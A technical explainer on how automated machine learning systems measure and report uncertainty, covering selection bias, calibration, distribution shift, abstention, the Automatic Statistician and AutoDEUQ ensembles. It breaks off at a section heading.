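# How automated machine learning systems signal doubt and involve people when data are unfamiliar

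## What automated machine learning is and where its doubt comes from

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that chooses, tunes and combines machine-learning models for a given dataset with little human work. The user supplies a table of past cases and names the column to predict, and the software returns a model that predicts that column for new cases. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other large companies have built AutoML packages, and several open systems are widely used. Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, put total downloads at more than 100,000 a month.

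A data scientist who builds a model by hand spends days working with the data and learns where records are sparse and which labels are unreliable. Automated machine learning (AutoML) saves that labour, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice when a model's predictions are uncertain or its input differs from its training data. The system therefore has to signal doubt itself, and its designers have to decide whether the signal leads to a warning, no answer or a decision by a person.

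### From a raw table to a deployed model

A bank might give an AutoML system a table of past loans. Each row is a borrower, the columns hold income, age, employment and loan size, and the last column records whether the borrower repaid. The system works out the type of each column, fills in missing values, turns categories into numbers and sets some rows aside for validation, which means scoring models on records they were not trained on. It then tries different pipelines, each of which combines data preparation, a learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings, or hyperparameters, such as the depth of a decision tree. The system scores each pipeline on the validation rows, keeps the best one or combines several, retrains the result on all the rows and delivers a model that can run inside the bank's loan software.

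The core of this is a search problem. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, named it the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization problem, CASH for short, and wrote it as

$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \arg\min_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

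Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available algorithms and $\Lambda^{(j)}$ the settings that algorithm $j$ allows. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the validation rows, such as the share of wrong answers, after training on the training rows. The loss is averaged over $k$ splits of the table, usually by cross-validation, in which each of $k$ parts (or folds) serves once as validation data while the others serve for training. The solution is the pair of algorithm and settings with the lowest average validation loss. Thornton and colleagues treated the choice of algorithm as one more setting, so that a single optimiser could search the whole space.

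There are too many pairs of algorithm and settings to try them all. Auto-WEKA covered 39 classification algorithms, some of which took others as components, and it used predictions to choose what to try next. It fitted a quick-to-run statistical model that predicted the loss from the settings, then ran the settings with the largest expected improvement on the best loss so far. It added the result to its records and repeated the process until the time budget ran out. Later systems search differently. AutoGluon, for example, trains a fixed portfolio of strong models and combines them.

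*Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes two rules for choosing the final model. The system either selects the single model with the best validation score or uses validation scores to build an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. Both rules depend on the validation rows, so a different sample of those rows may lead to a different final model.

### Four sources of doubt

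Two borrowers can match in every column and still differ in the outcome, because one of them lost a job the year after the data were recorded. No model that uses only these columns can tell them apart, and a million more rows of the same kind would not help. Doubt that comes from noise in the data is called aleatoric uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and suitable further data would reduce it. If the bank has lent to six self-employed people under 25, the estimate for a seventh is based on very little data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns a sine wave from points between −π and π. Outside that range its predictions go wrong, and a good uncertainty estimate widens there. Ensembles are one way to measure this doubt, because their members tend to disagree where data are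 scarce, and a variance formula can quantify the disagreement.

In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) further divide epistemic uncertainty into doubt about a model's parameters and doubt about whether it is the right kind of model. The second kind is directly relevant to AutoML, which replaces a person's choice of model with a search that compares pipelines on a limited number of validation rows. Choosing a pipeline this way adds further doubt, because another pipeline may be better and the chosen pipeline's score probably overstates its performance.

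The last source of doubt is change over time. Even a well-chosen model trained on plenty of data has learned from past borrowers, and next year's borrowers may behave differently.

### The winner's curse

Suppose an AutoML system tries 100 pipelines, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each on 400 records. The standard error of one score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest score would be on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the winner would score about 85% but still be right only 80% of the time in practice. According to *BRIDGE* (2026), a validation score is unbiased for a single model fixed beforehand, but picking models by that score introduces bias.

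Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, give a short proof. Let $m_i$ be the measured loss of pipeline $i$, with true average $E(m_i)$. The system reports the smallest measured loss, and by Jensen's inequality

$$E\left(\min_i m_i\right) \;\leq\; \min_i E(m_i)$$

The smallest measured loss is never higher than the measured loss of the truly best pipeline, so its average cannot be higher than that pipeline's average. The gap between the two averages depends on how many pipelines and records there are, how far the best pipeline leads the rest, and how correlated the pipelines' scores are.

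The 85% in the example is a high estimate because the candidates' errors are correlated. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the inflation in a small AutoML system of their own. A formula that assumes independent errors predicted an inflation of 1.30 accuracy points, but the average they measured was 0.27. All candidates were scored on the same test rows, so an easy set of rows raised every score together and gave no candidate an advantage. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the predicted inflation is relative to the candidates' common average and the measured inflation is relative to an already well-chosen candidate. The measured inflation also varied widely, from zero on two thirds of the datasets to 3.25 points on one.

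Their typical test set held about 6,000 rows. The problem is worse with small tables. Research on them mostly scores models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC. If each positive case is paired with each negative case, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the positive case the higher score. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0.9 means the model orders nine pairs out of ten correctly. Tsamardinos and colleagues report that with fewer than 100 records, the bias in AUROC is often between 0.05 and 0.10.

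The solution is to choose the winning pipeline using some of the data and evaluate it on separate data. Nested cross-validation holds out one part of the table, runs the entire search on the rest, scores the winning pipeline on the held-out part, and repeats this for every part. With $K$ parts and $C$ pipelines, this requires training $K^2C + K + 1$ models. For ten parts and 766 pipelines, that is 76,611 models, compared with 7,661 for the ordinary search.

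Tsamardinos and colleagues proposed bootstrap bias correction (BBC), a method that needs less computation because it trains no additional models. During cross-validation, each pipeline predicts every record while that record is held out from training. The system stores these predictions in a matrix with one row per record and one column per pipeline. BBC draws rows from this matrix at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original. On average, about 63% of the records are drawn at least once. BBC picks the pipeline that performs best on the drawn rows and scores it on the rows that weren't drawn. After several hundred repetitions, the average of these scores is the corrected estimate, and their spread gives an interval.

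Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML*, compared nine methods for computing these intervals. They ran JADBio, a commercial AutoML service, on 11 public datasets with 766 pipelines each, trained on 50 or 500 records, and used the remaining records to establish the true AUROC. They repeated this 100 times per dataset, so a 95% interval should contain the true value in at least 95 runs. Intervals that did not account for having selected the best-scoring pipeline contained it in 28 to 90 runs, depending on the dataset. Intervals from BBC contained it in 92 to 100 runs, and those from BBC-F, a faster variant that redraws whole folds instead of single records, in 90 to 99.

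Those margins are convincing, with some reservations. The corrected intervals are wide. With 50 training records, the lower limit from BBC was on average 0.13 to 0.24 below the true AUROC on four of the five datasets, which is enough to make a good model hard to tell from a mediocre one. With 500 records, the distance shrank to between 0.02 and 0.06. Three of the four authors worked for the company behind JADBio, and two of them had earlier invented BBC. Paraschakis and colleagues tested only two-class problems, and the reasoning behind BBC covers only searches that fix their list of pipelines in advance. A loop like Auto-WEKA's chooses each candidate based on earlier scores, and they leave open whether that adds a bias of its own. At least the failure of uncorrected intervals has support from another study. In a simulation with 150 records, *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add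 Value?* (2026) found that one common kind of 95% interval was reliable for a single candidate, but its coverage dropped to 70% with 100 candidates.

An inflated score harms predictions only when it leads the search to choose a model that isn't the best available. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed records from several large tuning studies, looking at runs in which the search had at some point improved on its starting settings. In about 60% of these runs, the final choice was also the best on test data among all the settings that had held the lead. In about 10%, it was worse than the starting settings. Repeated cross-validation and larger datasets made this rarer. Ensembles don't fully avoid the problem. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for models on tables, the most accurate models did not always get the most weight in the ensemble,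 probably because the way it is built favours models that do better on validation data than on test data.

### Calibration

The score of a whole model is one thing, and the probability it attaches to a single borrower another. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the cases given 80%, about 80% should turn out true. The usual measure of its absence is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps with the group sizes as weights. For 100 invented predictions:

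| Predictions in group | Average confidence | Correct answers | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 45 (90%) | 5 points | 2.5 |
| 30 | 75% | 18 (60%) | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 20 | 55% | 11 (55%) | 0 points | 0 |

The expected calibration error is 7 points, or 0.07. The figure depends somewhat on the number of groups, which the analyst picks by hand.

A low calibration error does not make a model's doubt useful. The model in the table got 74 of its 100 answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 74%, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have told from those numbers which 26 answers to check. Rabanser (2025) also distinguishes calibration from ranking in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, explaining that adjusting the probabilities alone cannot correct a wrong ranking of the cases, and that a system that withholds its most doubtful answers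 depends on that ranking.

### How the world can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$, may change while the distribution of the outcome given those inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. For example, the bank may open a branch near a university and get younger applicants, though a 22-year-old with a given income is as good a risk as before. Class frequencies may also change. If defaults rise from 5% to 10% of loans but the people who default look much like earlier defaulters, the model's estimates of default will be too low. Finally, the relation between inputs and outcome may change, as when borrowers with the same income and debts default more often after a rise in interest rates.

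An entirely new category is a more serious problem. If the bank introduces payment holidays, some loans will end in an outcome the model has no label for, so any answer it gives for them will be wrong. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a source or category that the training data did not represent.

A harmful shift lowers the model's accuracy, while a benign one changes the data without affecting accuracy. A detector that checks only the inputs can misjudge both. It may raise an alarm over the younger applicants, whom the model handles well, and it will miss the effect of the interest rate if the applicants look the same as before. That effect appears only in the loan outcomes, which can take years to arrive.

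Ordinary validation can't reveal changes over time, because a random split mixes old and new rows. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) estimated that ignoring time order inflated AUROC by an average of 0.023 on 14 datasets with genuine timestamps. The sample is small, and benchmark tables without real drift showed almost no effect, so this figure is a poor guide to what happens after a sudden break such as a recession.

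### Abstention, deferral and the scoring of warnings

A system that has some measure of its doubt can abstain, which means giving no prediction on an input, or defer, which means passing that decision to a person. A milder option is to return a list of possible answers, called a prediction set. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe abstention with two functions, the model $f$ and a selector $g$. The system outputs $f(x)$ when $g(x) = 1$ and nothing otherwise. Usually, $g$ compares the model's confidence with a threshold.

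One way to set the threshold is to assign penalties to wrong answers and abstentions. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for an abstention, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below 20%. This rule requires calibrated probabilities. The choice of threshold trades error against coverage, the share of inputs that receive an answer. A model that answers all 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong has a 10% error rate at full coverage. If it answers only its 800 most confident cases and gets 40 wrong, its error rate is 5% at 80% coverage. A plot of error against coverage for every possible threshold shows how well the measure of doubt identifies mistakes.

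A confidence threshold works well for inputs near the border between two classes, where noise makes either answer plausible. Ruggieri and Pugnana call withholding predictions on these inputs ambiguity rejection. They distinguish it from novelty rejection, which withholds predictions on inputs far from the training data. The two need different detectors because an ordinary classifier often assigns high confidence to inputs that are far from both the training data and the border. One medical system in their survey used an outlier detector to withhold predictions for patients younger than any in its training data.

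Deferral requires more information, because the system must estimate whether the person or the model is more likely to be right on a given case, and allow for the cost of the person's time. If the doubt comes from noise in the columns, a person who sees only those columns will do no better than the model. A loan officer who can call the applicant, or a doctor who can order another test, can add new information.

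Researchers score detectors of unfamiliar data with the same measures they use for classifiers. An AUROC of 0.9 means that when an unfamiliar input is paired at random with a familiar one, the unfamiliar input gets the higher warning score 90% of the time. The true-positive rate at a 5% false-alarm rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector catches when its threshold lets 5% of familiar inputs trigger a warning. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of warnings that are correct) and recall (the share of unfamiliar inputs caught), so a precision of 80% and a recall of 60% give an F1 of 0.69.

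The same detector can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another. If 10 unfamiliar inputs arrive among 1,000 familiar ones, a detector that catches 8 of the unfamiliar inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate also raises 50 false alarms. Only 8 of its 58 warnings are then correct, and its F1 score is 0.24. The people who have to read those warnings may soon stop reading them.

### Two moments for a person to step in

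People can take part while the system builds the model or when the model makes a prediction, but most AutoML research has left little room for them during model building. Lindauer and colleagues describe the typical product as a "press-the-button-once system" that returns one design. In the scheme they use, a machine-learning project has six phases: understanding the problem and the data, preparing the data, building the model, evaluating it, deploying it and monitoring it. Practitioners move back and forth between these phases, and often discover a constraint only when they discuss an intermediate result with someone who knows the field. Lindauer and colleagues therefore want tools that allow such discussions. They cite user studies as evidence of demand. In one study, participants returned to manual work for high-stakes projects because they could not interpret the AutoML tools' output.

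Some tools already let users see and influence the search. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) cites ATMSeer, a visual interface for inspecting candidate models and steering what the system tries next. The paper also notes that people who receive a finished pipeline still have to work out what the software did and whether the result is valid for their task.

People can intervene in different ways while the model is being built and once it is in use. During building, the bank's analyst can collect more records of self-employed borrowers, drop a misleading column or reject the winning pipeline, and each of these affects every later prediction. But the analyst cannot examine people who have not yet applied. By the time a loan officer can examine an applicant, the model is fixed, and the officer receives the case only if the system flags and defers it.

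## How the Automatic Statistician reports its assumptions

A bank's analyst can judge a winning pipeline by its assumptions only if they are visible. Most AutoML systems return a model and a score, but the Automatic Statistician, a research project begun at the University of Cambridge and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also produced a written report. *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2014) presented an early version called ABCD, short for Automatic Bayesian Covariance Discovery. ABCD takes a time series, searches for a model that fits it and describes the model's patterns in English.

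### Building a model from kernels

ABCD's models are Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Here the functions are curves through time. Observations shift the probability towards curves that pass close to them. The average of these curves is the forecast, and their spread gives the error bars. The calculation is manageable because the curve's values at any finite set of dates have a joint normal distribution. ABCD sets the mean of that distribution to zero, so it only has to choose the kernel, a formula for the covariance between the curve's values at two dates, $x$ and $x'$. If values a year apart have a high covariance, for example, curves with a yearly cycle become likely.

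There are five base kernels, each with its own wording in the report:

| Kernel | Covariance | As a noun | As a modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise (WN) | $\sigma^2$ if $x = x'$, otherwise 0 | uncorrelated noise | none |
| Constant (C) | $\sigma^2$ | constant | none |
| Linear (LIN) | $\sigma^2(x-\ell)(x'-\ell)$ | linear function | with linearly varying amplitude |
| Squared exponential (SE) | $\sigma^2\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$ | smooth function | whose shape changes smoothly |
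| Periodic (PER), simplest form | $\sigma^2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(x-x')}{p}\right)$ | periodic function | modulated by a periodic function |

$\sigma^2$ sets the size of the variation, and $p$ is the period. In the squared exponential kernel, $\ell$ is the lengthscale, roughly the distance over which values stay similar. In the linear kernel, $\ell$ is the date at which the line crosses zero.

Adding two kernels adds two independent functions, so LIN + PER describes a trend plus a cycle. Multiplying by SE removes the correlation between distant dates, so SE × PER describes a cycle whose shape changes gradually over the years. ABCD can also switch smoothly from one kernel to another around a date, called a changepoint, or apply a different kernel within a window of time.

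The search starts from white noise alone. In each round, ABCD creates variants of the current kernel by adding, multiplying or replacing base kernels or by inserting changepoints. It fits each variant's parameters from 10 random starting points and scores the result with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better:

$$\text{BIC}(M) = -2\log p(D \mid M) + |M|\log n$$

Here $p(D \mid M)$ is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all the curves the kernel allows. $|M|$ is the number of kernel parameters and $n$ is the number of data points. With 400 data points, adding a periodic kernel with three parameters adds 3 × log 400, or about 18, to the penalty. The addition therefore improves the score only if it raises the log marginal likelihood by more than 9, making the data about 8,000 times more probable. When Lloyd and colleagues dropped the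 penalty, the search overfitted.

The best variant becomes the starting point for the next round. Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014) explain in their slides *How to build an automatic statistician* that they chose this greedy search because it is simple and resembles the way people build models. Steinruecken, Smith and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Automatic Statistician* that the search can miss the best kernel because it never explores the branches it leaves behind. The BIC penalises a kernel for its parameters but not for the number of rival kernels the search has tried, so it does not remove the winner's curse.

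### Turning the kernel into sentences

ABCD multiplies out the selected kernel into a sum of products, then simplifies the products, for example by merging two SE factors into one. Because a sum of kernels corresponds to a sum of functions, ABCD describes each product separately. One factor supplies the noun, and the others become modifiers. If PER is present, it is always the noun.

For monthly numbers of airline passengers, the search chose LIN + SE × PER × LIN + SE + WN × LIN. In the second term, PER becomes "periodic function", SE becomes "approximately", and LIN becomes "with linearly increasing amplitude". The report also gives the fitted period, 1.0 years. Fixed rules produce the wording, so the report can't describe a pattern missing from the model, though the model may be wrong.

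The best-known example uses yearly data on solar irradiance, the energy reaching the Earth from the Sun, from 1610 to 2011. The data contain a cycle of about 11 years and a flat stretch from 1645 to 1715, known as the Maunder minimum, when sunspots were extremely rare. ABCD found eight components, and the first four explain 92.3% of the variation. The report describes the first as a constant and the second as another constant that "applies from 1643 until 1716", which matches the dates of the Maunder minimum to within two years. The third is a smooth function that applies outside those years.

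The fourth component is "approximately periodic with a period of 10.8 years" and also applies only until 1643 and from 1716 onwards. According to the report, its shape varies smoothly from cycle to cycle, with a lengthscale of 36.9 years. Adding it raises the explained variation from 72.8% to 92.3% and lowers the average error in cross-validation from 0.18 to 0.15.

The report also casts doubt on the model's smaller components. Adding components after the fifth lowers the cross-validated error by no more than 0.1%, and the report warns that these may be short-term trends, noise or "artefacts of the model or search procedure". The cross-validated error is more useful here than the percentage of variation explained, which can rise without any gain in prediction. In the airline report, the last component is pure noise, but it raises the explained variation from 99.8% to 100.0% and leaves the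 cross-validated error unchanged.

A reader who disagrees with an assumption needs a way to change it. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) tried a version of the program limited to linear models and found its output reasonable, but wanted a link to the code so that researchers could fit alternatives. Steinruecken and colleagues describe later interactive versions that let users correct data types, remove columns and choose which analyses to run.

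### Testing the forecasts

Lloyd and colleagues tested extrapolation on 13 real time series. They trained each method on the first 90% of a series, predicted the rest and divided the method's error by the smallest error any method achieved on that series, so the best possible score is 1. They ran two versions of ABCD. One searched for accuracy. The other multiplied out kernels during the search, which made the BIC penalise models with many components more heavily and made the reports shorter.

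The accuracy version had a median score of 1.07 and the more readable version 1.45. The best rival, a method using flexible spectral kernels, had a median of 1.54, and linear regression 3.19. Making the reports shorter thus reduced accuracy somewhat, but the readable version still had a lower median than every rival. On four series (call-centre, radio, unemployment and wage data), the accuracy version's error was more than twice that of the best method. For unemployment, the best method was linear regression.

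The comparison left out autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own recent values and are a standard forecasting tool. It also scored only the forecasts, not how often the error bars contained the true values.

### Why the error bars can mislead

For a date $x_*$, the variance of the curve after seeing the data is

$$\text{Var}[f(x_*)] = k(x_*, x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \tau^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

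The vector $\mathbf{k}_*$ holds the covariances between the new date and the observed dates, $K$ holds those among the observed dates, and $\tau^2$ is the noise variance. With a squared exponential kernel, the covariances in $\mathbf{k}_*$ shrink as the new date gets further from the observed dates, so the error bars widen, which is useful for signalling unfamiliar inputs. If there is one exact observation, the standard deviation is 47% of its maximum $\sigma$ at half a lengthscale away, 80% at one lengthscale and 99% at two.

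The observed values affect the error bars only through the kernel and parameters that the search has fitted to them, and the formula for the error bars treats both as correct. Ensembles are another way to estimate uncertainty, since they can combine models with different assumptions.

An invented example shows how badly overconfident a long-range forecast can be. Monthly sales peak at 10 units above their average every June and fall to 10 units below it every December, with random noise of standard deviation 1. After ten years of data, the search correctly picks the cosine form of the periodic kernel, plus noise. The model then has to estimate only the sizes of a cosine wave and a sine wave, and 120 observations give each estimate a standard error of about √(2/120) = 0.13. The uncertainty about the cycle is the same at every date, so the 95% interval for a month's sales is about 2 units either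 side of the forecast, both for next month and for a month 50 years away.

Suppose the cycle stops just after the tenth year, and sales stay at their average apart from the noise. The forecast for June is still 10 ± 2, but the true figure is near 0. The intervals remain reliable only in March and September, when the old cycle crossed the average. Over a whole year, the 95% interval contains the true value in only about 16% of months.

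Multiplying by SE makes the error bars widen with time, but at a rate learned from past data. In the solar model, the lengthscale of 36.9 years gives a correlation of 0.96 between the cycle's shape now and its shape one period later, so the model assigns little probability to an abrupt change within the next cycle. ABCD also fixes the dates of the changepoints from the data and assumes that the last regime continues, so the forecast doesn't allow for a second Maunder minimum. But an astronomer can read in the written report that the cycle applies "from 1716 onwards" and question that assumption.

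Readers may not be inclined to question ABCD's extrapolations. Steinruecken and colleagues report an experiment in which participants preferred them to those of two other Gaussian-process methods. The extrapolations that participants drew themselves were also closest to ABCD's. If people and the model tend to continue a pattern in the same way, a human check is less likely to catch cases where the pattern breaks.

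### Checking the model against simulated data

Model criticism looks for misfit directly. If a model is good, data simulated from it should resemble the real data. Lloyd and Ghahramani, in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, automated this comparison. An analyst would normally have to decide which feature to compare, such as the variance or the largest value. Their test instead searches a large family of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between the simulated points $s_i$ and the real points $r_j$. Up to scale, that function is

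$$\hat f(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} k(z, s_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} k(z, r_j)$$

Here $k$ measures how close two points are. The function is high where the model produces too many points and low where it produces too few, so it also shows where the model fails. To judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, the test repeats the comparison, replacing the real dataset with new simulated ones. The p-value is the share of these new datasets that differ from the simulations at least as much as the real data do.

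Lloyd and Ghahramani applied the test to the same 13 series, fitting each model to a random half of the data and checking it on the other half. After correction for multiple tests, ABCD's models showed significant misfit on four series: internet traffic, radio, unemployment and wages. Linear regression had a p-value of 0.00 on 11 of the series. In the unemployment data, outliers recurred at similar dates. ABCD assumes normally distributed values, so it estimated too large a variance there.

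Three of those four series are also among the four on which ABCD's extrapolation error was more than twice the best. An overlap that large would arise by chance about one time in 20. This is weak evidence, since there are only 13 series and the cut-off was chosen after the fact, but it suggests that misfit to past data can be a warning sign of poor forecasts.

The Automatic Statistician's reports could include such warnings. *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence* (Ghahramani, 2015) reproduces a report on a sulphuric acid series. Its summary included a warning of "statistically significant discrepancies between the data and model" in the first of nine components. The kernel test found no misfit on the same series (p = 0.52), but it examined a model fitted to half the data, and the report used other checks. *The Automatic Statistician* (Ghahramani, 2015), a set of slides,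 lists these as posterior predictive checks (comparisons with data simulated from the fitted model), dependence tests and tests of the residuals (the errors left after fitting).

Passing a check is therefore weak reassurance. Lloyd and Ghahramani demonstrated this with 66 historical measurements of the speed of light, two of which are extreme outliers. They deliberately fitted a normal distribution to the other 64. The test returned a p-value of about 0.5, although the model explained the two outliers very poorly, because the test is designed to find misfit that affects many points. In the sales example, the model described the ten years of data correctly, so only a check on sales after the change could have revealed a problem.

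### Language models as modellers and critics

ABCD can find only the patterns its designers built into its kernels, and describe them only in phrases they wrote. In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) replaced both with a language model. Their system, BoxLM, gives GPT-4V a description and a plot of the data and prompts it to write candidate models as short programs. Standard software fits these programs, and a language model then critiques them using their scores and predictions to guide the next round.

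BoxLM can also search over kernels alone. On six time series, its average error was lower than that of the Automatic Statistician's kernel search on three, higher on two and equal on one. Six series are too few to show that either is better, but the language model matched a search procedure that experts designed by hand. Writing models as programs also allows many kinds of model that ABCD cannot express. But a freely written critique, unlike ABCD's fixed phrases, may describe a problem that does not exist.

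*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) turns each criticism of a fitted model into a statistical test. A language model reads a description of the dataset and the fitted model's code, then writes small Python functions that each calculate one summary statistic, such as the difference in spread between two groups. CriticAL calculates each statistic on the real data and on many datasets simulated from the fitted model. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with a value at least as high as the real one. If 24 independent statistics each had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 71%. CriticAL therefore applies a Bonferroni correction, which in this case requires a p-value below 0.05/24, or about 0.002.

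In one experiment, Li and colleagues simulated measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, that depended on uranium levels and the floor of the house, and gave the critics a model that left out the floor. Of CriticAL's 20 critiques, five passed its statistical test, and four of these correctly identified the missing floor variable. A language model without the test produced generic advice, which often led to revised models that included irrelevant columns. In a larger simulation, CriticAL's false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. It also detected more real faults than a check of only the mean and variance, but that check was a weak comparison because some planted faults were in the tails of the distribution.

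On real datasets, a second language model used the critiques to revise models written by experts. In 82% of cases, the revised model beat the original by more than two standard errors on a cross-validation score. The winner's curse probably inflates this figure, since Li and colleagues reported the best of several revisions for each dataset. CriticAL also has no direct access to the data. In one case, it failed to suggest a suitable transformation for a model that predicted negative values for a quantity that can't be negative. Data-science agents rely on language models even more, using them to build whole models from a written request.

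## How AutoDEUQ measures uncertainty by searching for an ensemble

The error bars of the Automatic Statistician depend on the one kernel that its search selected. An AutoML search often trains hundreds of models before it selects one, and the rejected models can help to measure uncertainty. AutoDEUQ (Automated Deep Ensemble with Uncertainty Quantification; Egele, Lusch and colleagues, 2021) searches for neural networks that predict a number, stores all 500 networks it has trained and combines five of them. It measures epistemic uncertainty by how much their predictions differ.

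An ordinary deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, consists of one network design trained several times from different random starting weights. Egele and colleagues argued that such networks are often too similar for their predictions to differ where they should. Their AutoDEUQ search varies both the network's design and how it is trained.

### Training, searching and selecting

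Each network in AutoDEUQ outputs two numbers for an input $x$: a predicted mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which together define a normal distribution. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the observed value $y$:

$$\ell = \frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}$$

The first term penalises wide distributions and the second penalises errors that are large for the predicted variance. Suppose a prediction misses by 2. Leaving out the constant, the loss is 2.00 if the predicted variance is 1, 1.19 if it is 4, and 1.51 if it is 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so over many similar inputs the network learns to predict the typical squared error in that region, which serves as its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The estimate can include model error as well as noise in the data, because a network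 that fits the mean badly will predict a larger variance to account for its errors.

The search covers the number of units in each layer, the activation functions, the shortcuts between layers, and training settings such as the learning rate, batch size and optimiser. With five layers, there are more than 170 billion possible designs even without the shortcuts. AutoDEUQ chooses designs by aging evolution. It draws a few networks from the current population, copies the best one with one random change, and replaces the oldest network with the copy. For the training settings, it uses a statistical model to predict which untried values are likely to work well, much as Auto-WEKA does. Many graphics processors train networks in parallel until the catalogue holds 500.

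A greedy procedure then builds the ensemble. It starts with the network that has the lowest loss on the validation data. At each step, it tries adding each network in the catalogue in turn and keeps the one that lowers the ensemble's loss most. It stops at five different networks, or earlier if no addition lowers the loss.

This rule adds a network to the ensemble only if it offsets the other networks' errors on the validation rows. That favours networks that are accurate but make different mistakes, though the rule doesn't reward disagreement directly. The validation rows come from the same source as the training rows, so the selection doesn't test how the networks behave on unfamiliar inputs.

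### Splitting the variance

The ensemble's prediction $\mu_{\mathcal E}$ is the average of its members' means. By the law of total variance, the variance of the combined distribution is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. For $K$ networks, AutoDEUQ estimates it as

$$\sigma^2_{\mathcal E} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(\mu_i-\mu_{\mathcal E})^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

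Take five networks that each state a variance of 4 for a given input:

| Predicted means | Average | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10.5, 9.5, 10, 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.125 | 4.125 |
| 10, 11, 9, 10, 15 | 11 | 4 | 5.5 | 9.5 |

In the first row, the networks all predict a noisy outcome, but in the second row, more than half of the variance comes from disagreement between their predictions. If the input were a loan application, the bank could look for similar past loans to add to the training data, or pass the case to a loan officer.

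Five networks give only a rough estimate of disagreement. Without the network that predicted 15, the epistemic part in the second row would be 0.67 instead of 5.5. The split also works only if the networks disagree when they lack data. If all five make the same mistake, the epistemic part is small even though the prediction is wrong.

### A test with a gap in the training data

Egele and colleagues first tested AutoDEUQ on a problem with one input. They drew 200 noisy training points from the curve $y = 2\sin x$ with $x$ between −30 and −20, and 200 more with $x$ between 20 and 30, where the noise had four times the variance. They then tested the networks on the range from −40 to 40, which included the gap between the two groups and the regions beyond them. A good estimate of aleatoric uncertainty should show the two noise levels, and epistemic uncertainty should grow where there was no training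 data.

AutoDEUQ did both. Its epistemic uncertainty rose with distance from the data and was larger beyond the edges than in the gap. Egele and colleagues then tested two restricted searches, one that varied only the network designs, with hand-tuned training settings, and one that varied only the settings, with a hand-tuned design. Both still estimated the noise well but underestimated the epistemic uncertainty in the gap. The ordinary approach, 500 random restarts of one hand-tuned network followed by the same greedy selection, also failed to represent epistemic uncertainty well. Egele and colleagues suggest that the problem was so simple that every restart produced nearly the same network.

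Egele and colleagues also compared search methods. Random search gave the worst uncertainty estimates and the lowest diversity score for the selected designs, 1.41 against 3.17 for AutoDEUQ. Few of its 500 networks were accurate, so the greedy step had little to choose from. A search that used Bayesian optimisation for everything had a higher diversity score than AutoDEUQ, at 3.49, but they considered its epistemic uncertainty too large.

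The diversity scores are weak evidence. Egele and colleagues computed them by measuring the distances between the selected designs, dividing them by their overall norm and adding them up. Doubling every distance would leave the score unchanged, so it mostly reflects how evenly the designs are spread. The epistemic uncertainty curves also have no correct values to be compared with, and the judgements of "too large" and "poor" were made by eye from plots of a single invented dataset. The plots do support the narrower claim that random restarts can agree closely where none of the networks has seen data.

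### Ten regression benchmarks

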